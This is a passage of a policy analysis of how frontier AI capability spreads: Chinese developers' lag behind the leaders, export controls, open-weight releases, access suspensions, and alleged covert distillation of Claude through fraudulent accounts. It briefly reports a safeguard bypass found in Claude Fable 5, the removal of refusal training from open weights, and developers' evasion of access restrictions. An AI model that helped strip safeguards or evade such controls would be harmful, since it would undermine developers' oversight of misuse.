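
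DeepSeek was also increasing its compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so V4-Pro, released less than seven months later, took about two and a half times as much. A follower that raises its budget this fast will catch up sooner than the formula predicts for a fixed budget. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning.

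The next step came from a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, which was released on 10 September and uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) claims that it outperforms V4-Pro, and began sending V4-Pro's customers to it four days after its release. If the claim is right, DeepSeek needed less than five months to match its flagship with a model that does at most a third of the computation per token. The early third-party evidence in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) supports better performance for the price, but no clear lead in ability.

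Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports that an October update scored 77 on a software-development benchmark, against 74 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek ran those tests itself, and neither American model was its developer's best by then. The price difference is easier to verify. DeepSeek charged $0.59 per million tokens of output outside peak hours, while the two American models cost $25 and $20. These are prices for using the models, so they are weak evidence of training costs, but they do suggest that the leaders' early start has not kept cheaper rivals out of the market.

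DeepSeek's openness helps other followers more than it helps DeepSeek catch the leaders, who can read the same papers. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 largely on DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting weights that outside researchers invented and Moonshot adapted for large models. This exchange may explain why several Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Z.ai has done so even though the US government put the company, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo language model only in 2025 and has since joined the developers of large open-weight models.

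### Do export controls slow the followers down?

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the model, such controls act on f_h, because a Chinese developer pays more for each operation or cannot buy as many as it wants at any price. Halving a follower's compute has the same effect as doubling R, and adds 4.6 months to the lag at g = 6 or two months at g = 60. This delay occurs only once unless the gap in compute keeps widening, so even a strict control would gain the leaders only months.

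There is some direct evidence that DeepSeek is short of compute. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, says DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, but disagreements over terms in both countries were still holding up shipments in April, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. In October DeepSeek's servers went down for about five hours, and Folha de Pernambuco's *DeepSeek atualiza modelo de IA e intensifica disputa com concorrentes dos EUA* says some experts blamed a lack of computing resources. DeepSeek also charges double at peak hours.

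DeepSeek's next flagship has also been slow to appear. In September the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) expected the model, V4.1-Pro, in the second half of October. On 8 November Ifeng carried an unofficial report that DeepSeek had only begun testing it on some users.

None of this proves that the controls are holding back training. Low prices can overload a company that has plenty of chips, and developers everywhere miss dates that other people set for them. The outages show a shortage of computing for customers. That shortage affects training to the extent that DeepSeek has to use the same chips for both, and outsiders cannot see how much it does. The company has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether any were under an export ban.

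The main evidence on the other side is that Chinese developers kept up through four years of controls, and that DeepSeek more than doubled its training compute during the fourth. Scarcity may even have pushed DeepSeek to find some of its efficiency gains. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first version of the rules, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way of overlapping communication with calculation so that slow connections cause little delay. Still, the lags might have been shorter without the controls, and nobody can measure by how much. The controls seem to slow these developers without stopping them, probably by no more than several months.

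Much now depends on Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei says developers used its chips in part of V4's training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that in June the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips had carried out post-training on V4-Pro. A technical paper on the same kind of work, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), followed in July. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less compute than the first stage, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens. Chinese chips run finished models well, but their makers were struggling with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026).

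DeepSeek's recent releases fit that description. The code it published in December, covered in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), is for running V4.1-Flash, not training it. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report, without details, that future DeepSeek models will rely on Huawei chips for training. It also lists several Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and notes that none of their developers has advertised training on Chinese chips. Any developer that had trained on them would have an obvious reason to advertise it.

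Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. They consider the software mature but report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, which limits the computing power each production run yields. If Huawei solves that problem, American controls will lose most of their effect on R. Until then, China's distance from the frontier depends partly on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell. If a body admitted states by their distance from the leader, the United States could use its export policy to help decide whether its main rival qualified.

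## Who holds a capability once a model's weights are public?

American chip policy can slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a better model. It does much less to stop a ministry in another country from running a model that the Chinese developer has already published. Whether the ministry then "holds" the capability depends on what holding means, and there are four plausible senses:

- production: being able to build the next model;
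- possession: having a copy of the weights;
- running capacity: having enough chips to run the model at scale;
- access: being able to use the model through someone else's service.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers only access to the model. Publishing the weights gives outsiders their own copy, but it does much less to increase their capacity to produce such a model or run it.

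### What a release contains

A developer that releases a model publishes its weights, a description of its structure and usually some code for running it. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the weights already work well and need only small adjustments.

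A release of weights usually leaves out the training data, the full method and records of failed experiments. It also can't include the developer's chips or staff. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, explain their methods in detailed papers, but others reveal little. About half of the leading models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, come with no statement of the hardware used to train them, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

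A copy of the weights is therefore useful for making variants of today's model but much less useful for making its successor. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* cites figures from a South Korean think tank that show how quickly fine-tuning spreads. Accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3 per cent of them were built on Chinese models, up from 1.2 per cent in 2023. However, a developer who fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen still depends on Alibaba for the next Qwen.

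The missing parts may also be getting more important. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while the share used for the first stage of training would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. The published weights contain the results of both stages, but further post-training requires specialised data that is not in the file. Even the leading Chinese laboratories still buy some of this data.

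Experienced researchers are scarce too, and they are slow to relocate. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. A team doesn't have to be enormous, since DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But a government that downloads DeepSeek's weights doesn't get DeepSeek's staff.

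### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can delete the weights from its own page but not from other people's machines. Many of those people also publish copies. Hugging Face (2026) found that models from independent developers made up 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, compared with 17 per cent before 2022. These developers often compress or adapt a company's model and share the result, so a withdrawn model would survive in versions with other names and owners. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 such derivatives.

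The developer also loses control of most of its safeguards. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone who runs a private copy doesn't have to do any of this. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, that training stays in the published weights, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

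Controlling the servers is especially useful when somebody finds a flaw. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Within weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The filter protects every copy of the model because Anthropic decides how each one runs. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, anyone could have kept using it without the filter.

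A government with its own copy benefits from the developer's loss of control. It can keep its data on its own machines, and the developer cannot change the model or take it away. But the copy doesn't improve by itself. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the government would still have its model, but the model would fall further behind the frontier over time.

### Who publishes the leading open models, and who uses them

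Most of the largest open-weight models come from China. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) about Hugging Face's summer report, compares the largest new models of each month from January to July 2026. The Chinese ones had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, no original American model reached 130 billion. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, including versions converted to run on particular chips. Nvidia, Meta and several smaller Western companies released new models in the autumn, followed by Amazon in December, but Chinese models were still the majority of the most popular ones on Hugging Face.

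Chinese models also accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the year before Hugging Face's March report, more than any other country's. The Chinese share of the world's copies of powerful models may be different, because models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads for which the size is known. Models with more than 100 billion account for only 1 per cent, though a government needs to download a large model only once. Hugging Face attributes the preference for small models partly to cost and a lack of suitable hardware, and notes that automated systems inflate these models' download counts.

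Whether Chinese or American models appear to lead in use depends on the measure. OpenRouter is a service through which software developers buy access to models from many companies. Chinese models produced 73 per cent of its output in the latest week tracked by 3 December, against 19 per cent for American models, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that American models had an 81 per cent share of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and have reason to seek low prices, so they are probably not typical of AI users.

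Those customers also have only access, even when they use an open-weight model. But their access is more secure than access to a closed model, because any company with enough chips can offer the same weights. If one supplier raises its prices or shuts down, customers can move to another. AISI did not need DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own services to test their models, because other suppliers offered the models too.

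A state with a copy of an open model also does not get every capability of the leading models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both solved 69 per cent of the tasks, and Fable 5 solved 70 per cent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent. A state with these open models comes close to the leading models' programming ability but has very little of their ability in science.

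### What it costs to run an open model

AISI compared costs in July 2026, using the prices that developers advertise for access to their models.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a cyber range, 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short cyber task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
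| One short cyber task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

For the short tasks, AISI counted only those that both models in a pair solved every time, so the comparison is fair but leaves out harder work. The cyber range figures are prices for the same number of tokens, regardless of how far each model got. DeepSeek V4 Pro made less progress with its $1.19 of tokens than the Anthropic models made with the same number.

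Prices per token can also exaggerate the difference in other ways. In the South Korean study, output from Chinese models cost about a thirty-fourth as much as output from the top models, but a full benchmark run cost about a quarter as much. A model that needs more tokens to finish a task loses some of the savings from cheaper tokens. Similarly, the average cost per task on DeepSWE was $3.99 for GLM-5.3 and $13.41 for Fable 5. For work of similar quality, a threefold or fourfold saving seems a safer assumption than the larger one suggested by DeepSeek's extreme prices.

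These are the costs of buying access. A government that runs its own copy pays for chips, electricity and engineers instead, and its costs depend on how busy it keeps the chips. The computing itself is modest compared with training. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per active parameter per token. For V4 Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters for each token, one attempt at the cyber range therefore takes about

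2 × (49 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 9.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is roughly a millionth of the compute DeepSeek needed to train the model. Memory is a bigger obstacle for a small user. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill twelve chips, or six if compressed to half a byte per parameter, which a university could manage.

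Running the model for a whole government is much harder. Suppose a million officials each use 100,000 tokens a day, which is plausible if they give long tasks to AI agents. V4 Pro would need about 10²² operations a day, enough to keep 113 chips busy around the clock at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Chips usually run well below their top speed when generating text, so the real number could easily exceed a thousand. A state with the weights can do a few important things with the model, but it needs a data centre to use it widely.

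### Where the chips are

Computing power is distributed very unevenly, even between the two leading countries. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, considers advanced chips and memory the main limit on China's computing power, and thinks China is far behind the United States in both. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but industry accounts for almost two-thirds of its consumption, and more electricity cannot make up for missing chips. DeepSeek's server failures and its doubled prices at peak hours may result from this shortage.

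Other governments are trying to build capacity from a lower base. South Korea has put around 200 billion won ($151 million) into its programme for home-grown AI, only about one and a half times what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Britain has announced a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Hugging Face says that public funding for data centres is increasingly debated in Britain and the rest of Europe, and that the developers of closed models still have far more computing power than the people who work on open ones.

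Releasing weights does not even this out. If anything, it makes chips more valuable, because their owners have better models to run on them. Most states also still depend on foreign suppliers for chips. A country can keep using the Nvidia chips it already has, but it must buy more to serve more people, and the US government has shown with China that it is willing to restrict such sales.

### How quickly access can end

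Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe the order as a private letter from the Commerce Department that required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access.

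Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July after almost three weeks offline. Customers had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before the shutdown.

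The order was a new use of export controls. Earlier American controls had restricted the chips and tools behind AI rather than foreigners' access to the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The government gave no detailed reasons in its letter, but it was worried about the technique Amazon's researchers had found for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the technique revealed nothing special, because several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order denied foreigners a skill they could still get from a Chinese model.

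Friendly relations with Washington did not protect British customers, who lost Fable 5 with everybody else even though AISI had helped to test its safeguards before the launch. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, responded by raising technological sovereignty and pointing to the government's investment in chips. Chips would have let Britain run an open-weight model in the meantime, but they would not have restored access to Fable 5, because only Anthropic could decide where that model's weights ran.

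The suspension was short, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one. But a similar intervention followed later that month, when OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners that the Trump administration had approved. A state that depends on the newest closed models can lose access to them for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

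### What four kinds of state hold

The US government did not own Fable 5's weights or employ the people who built it, but could decide within hours who used the model. Because of that authority, the table below counts companies' capability as their government's for the United States and China, and compares the two countries with two kinds of state that have no leading developer.

| State | Production | Possession | Running capacity | Access |
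|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, at the frontier | Its companies' closed models and all open ones | More than China | Yes, and can cut off foreigners |
| China | Yes, some months behind | Its companies' closed models and all open ones | Short of advanced chips | Yes, to its own companies' services |
| Middle power that hosts a Chinese open-weight model | No | Open models only | Limited to the chips it has bought | Buys closed models but can lose them |
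| State that only buys access | No | None, until it downloads an open model | None | Can lose it at any time |

Possession spreads as soon as the weights are released, because the state in the bottom row can then get the same file as China, and neither the Chinese nor the US government can take it back. Access spreads almost as quickly, because suppliers in many countries can offer the model. Running capacity spreads slowly, because governments have to find money for data centres and persuade somebody to sell them chips. Production hardly spreads through the release. Published weights and papers help developers that already have a strong team and plenty of compute, as Moonshot showed by building on DeepSeek's design, but most states have neither.

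The middle power is the hardest case for a membership rule. It is much more independent than a state that buys access, since it can use its model in ways that the developer, China and the United States all oppose. An agreement on how governments may use existing models would be weaker without it. But it cannot build the next model or stop anyone else from doing so, so an agreement on what developers may train would lose little without it.

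## How much of the catching up is due to distillation?

China counts as a producer because its developers train their own models. But American companies and officials allege that several of these developers used distillation to copy some of their models' abilities from American ones. If so, some of China's production depends on access to American models and could slow when that access ends. It is hard to tell how large the effect is, because most of the public evidence comes from the accusers.

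### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and its scores are 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. At T = 1 the probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. At T = 4 they are 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 per cent. The order stays the same, but the differences among the less likely answers become easier to learn from.

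Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the classic form of the technique. A smaller model, the student, adjusts its weights until its probabilities q are close to the probabilities p of a larger model, the teacher, with both at the same raised temperature. In effect, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match exactly:

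KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The student therefore learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. But the method requires the teacher's full probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model but only the developer has for a closed one.

Customers of a paid service usually see only text, so their student learns to give a high probability to each token of the teacher's answers. With unlimited answers, this would give the same result as matching the full probabilities at T = 1, but each answer reveals much less than the full probabilities do. In the example, Melbourne would appear only about once in 63 answers.

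Text can still be very useful if it includes the steps behind the answer. A worked solution shows how to divide a problem into steps, and the record of an agent's session shows which tools it used and how it recovered from errors. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and those grades can be used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good attempts. Neither the text nor the grades give the student's developer the teacher's training data or research methods. The student also needs a good base model, which takes a lot of compute to build.

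Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, so distillation is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. A company that does this does not rely on another developer's model. Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale copying that breaks its terms of service and its ban on selling Claude in China. American export controls did not cover such copying in June 2026, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

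### The allegations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and its answer. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It said some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

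In September, Anthropic made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), now accusing seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table combines the February counts with later ones from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
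|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |

These counts include only what Anthropic detected and attributed, so they can change as it investigates. Tom's Hardware reports that in June Anthropic had told two senators of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June. Either Alibaba greatly expanded its use of Claude that summer or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

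OpenAI's accusations mainly concern DeepSeek. In a February letter to a committee of the House of Representatives, OpenAI cited evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security, it also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The White House followed in April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China but named no company. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios also wrote that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. On 8 September, three American security agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement"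 of the accused companies' strategy. CyberScoop indicates that they based this conclusion on the scale of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies find the answers useful but much weaker evidence that their models would be poor without them.

### The replies and the American response

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer) and said that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously (TechRadar). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company wrote that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such answers when training the base model.

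DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, since the web is full of AI-generated text, but it does not explain the conduct described in Anthropic's 2026 allegations. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and cites their alleged dependence on American models as a reason for keeping export controls. It has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

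The US government has mostly issued warnings and made preparations. Kratsios's memo promised to share intelligence with American developers and to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* examines. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who had carried out such campaigns. It would also create a public list of offenders, require a decision on whether to put them on a trade blacklist, and allow the president to freeze their property.

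To defend themselves, developers have tightened checks on new accounts and used software to detect suspicious patterns of requests. They could do more if they shared what they find, but uncertainty about competition law has limited such sharing, according to Just Security. The toughest recent American measure concerns chips. Since 19 November, operators of data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power (more than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips).

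### How much a student can gain

Early experiments suggested that a model trained on another model's answers mainly learned their style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models improved little on tests of knowledge and problem-solving outside the tasks that their training examples covered. Using a stronger base model helped much more than adding examples.

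Worked solutions were far more valuable. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 correct answers to 15.

DeepSeek's R1 paper, first published in January 2025, compares distillation with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek gave one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model extensive reinforcement learning, so that it improved by practising on problems. It fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples, prepared mostly with R1. On the same competition, the model that practised alone scored 47 per cent, the distilled model 72.6 per cent and R1 itself 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek still concluded that going beyond the existing limits would probably need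 stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

These experiments used small student models and a short mathematics test with answers a computer can check. Nobody has published a similar comparison for a model with a trillion parameters. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it gives no figures.

The experiments do show that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges counted in February, and MiniMax for about 80 per cent. Yet CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months later, to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested. That may mean DeepSeek relied mostly on its own engineering. But its 150,000 exchanges were 150 times as many examples as the *s1* experiment used, and it may have collected more from OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's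 larger collection could have been repetitive or useless.

The September figures weaken the case for DeepSeek's independence but don't settle it. At its alleged rate in July, DeepSeek would have collected its whole February total in about four hours. V4 Pro came out in April, so the July exchanges cannot explain its performance, but they could have helped V4.1-Flash, which came out in September.

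Distillation could explain a large part of the short lags even if followers did half the work themselves. A technique that halved a follower's costs would shorten its lag by two to five months, as much as losing half its compute would lengthen it. A follower that would otherwise be eight or nine months behind could be four months behind. Whether distillation halves costs is unknown. Just Security strongly supports American countermeasures but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

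### Kimi K3's uneven profile

Some observers have looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on AISI's 32-step cyber range and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that measure how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into an attack. The table gives their results, with the more precise percentages from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

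| Model | ExploitBench score | Tasks on which it achieved the most serious result | Average steps completed on the cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models, average | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

Kimi K3 scored less than half the American score, although it was only a point behind Fable 5 on the software-engineering test DeepSWE. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for this difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so answers on that subject would be rare in any training set built from Claude's outputs. The testers had switched off these protections on the American models, so they were measuring abilities that a student model could hardly have copied through the public service.

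That reasoning is sensible, but other evidence counts against it. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude, but CAISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. If distillation left a gap in cyber skills, GLM-5.2 should have had one too.

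K3's scores have simpler explanations than distillation, and a company that had never seen an answer from Claude could have produced them. Moonshot may never have made cyberattacks a priority. CAISI found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only a modest improvement on an older DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Two American models had also made unusually large jumps in cyber skills three months before K3 appeared. Followers tend to do worse on long tasks anyway, and developing an attack takes many steps.

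Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable specifically to improve K3. The dates leave little time for this, since customers could use Fable 5 for three days in June and then again from 1 July, about two weeks before K3's release on the 16th. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers late in post-training, but Fable can hardly account for most of K3's ability. Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. Infobae describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which gave up because the defences were too strong. According to Anthropic, Moonshot mostly used the older Opus models, which are a more credible source of help for K3.

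### What happens when access ends

The best evidence that a developer depends on distillation would be what happened after it lost access to the models it distills from. Something like this began in the autumn of 2026. A Reuters report based on anonymous sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said that better safeguards against distillation had slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said that the safeguards were part of the reason for the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

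The two causes should affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to teachers mainly affects post-training, and so the updates between major releases. Losing compute mainly affects pretraining, the first stage of building a flagship. If he is right, the delay to GLM-5.5 is weak evidence of dependence on distillation, because a chip shortage would delay a new flagship. Zhipu did release an update, GLM-5.4, that same month.

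Moonshot's record is also evidence against heavy dependence on distillation. In September, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted Moonshot's campaign to distill Claude. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag on Raschka's index was a month shorter than K3's. If Moonshot had relied heavily on Claude, its lag should have grown. However, Moonshot may have used answers it had already collected, and a source told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

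That switch shows how hard it is to cut a student off. Every developer of a strong closed model would have to block it at the same time, and it could still learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Weaker Chinese developers could use Kimi or DeepSeek as their teacher and benefit indirectly from American models, even if no American company ever found them among its customers.

A developer that depends on distillation could lose its seat soon after losing access to its teachers. Suppose it stays four months behind the leaders with a teacher's help but would be twelve months behind on its own. If it loses all its teachers, it makes no visible progress for eight months, until its own research catches up with what it had borrowed, and its lag grows from four months to twelve. Under a six-month rule, it would qualify on the day it lost access and fail just over two months later,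 even though its own research had not got worse.

A developer with dependent capability can match old results with the help of a teacher model, while one with independent capability can keep improving without a teacher. The difference matters most for an agreement to slow the training of more powerful models. If the leaders stopped, a dependent developer would soon run out of better models to copy, but an independent one could continue and overtake them, so it is much more important that the independent developer joins. Dependence matters far less for an agreement on publishing weights, because a copied model can be just as dangerous as an original and its developer can release it to everyone.

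### Telling dependent from independent capability

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment inside the company, in which the developer post-trained one base model twice, once with all its data and once without any material from other developers' models. The difference in scores would measure how much distillation contributed. The developer would have to open its training records to inspectors, and a Chinese company would be very unlikely to do that for an American agency. The House bill calls for findings on the role of distillation at each company, but American officials would have to rely largely on intelligence and on the accusers' data.

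Outside evaluators can learn something about distillation by testing skills that the likely teacher models refuse to demonstrate. They would need to test several such skills, since Kimi K3's cyber scores alone have too many possible explanations. They should also run the weights themselves. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly sent about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If true, someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service at that time may have received Claude's answers instead.

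Being first is stronger evidence of independence, because no teacher model can supply a result that no model has yet achieved. On 3 December an American model led Raschka's index, so no Chinese developer could cite the top score there as evidence. But leading is too strict a test for membership. A developer with good methods and too few chips could stay several months behind for years without copying anyone, and could still keep improving if the leaders stopped.

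## Does the spread of capability defeat the case for capability-based membership?

A developer that stays several months behind, with or without copying, still reaches the leaders' present level within months. Others reach it later, and once one of them publishes its weights, anybody can have a copy. This suggests an argument against reserving seats for capability holders:

1. A body gives seats to capability holders because they can prevent the harm that the capability could do.
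2. The capability spreads to many others.
3. A small group of holders can therefore no longer prevent the harm.
4. So the reason for having a small group fails.

The claim that holders can prevent the harm contains two claims, that nobody can prevent it without them and that they can prevent it by themselves. If only two developers have a capability and can prevent its theft, both claims are true, because an agreement between their two governments covers everyone who could misuse the capability or give it away. If eight more developers then catch up, the agreement still needs the original two governments, since a developer under either could publish the weights, but those two are no longer enough. The spread of capability therefore weakens the case for leaving everyone else out, but not the case for including the first holders.

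### Frontier dangers and fixed-level dangers

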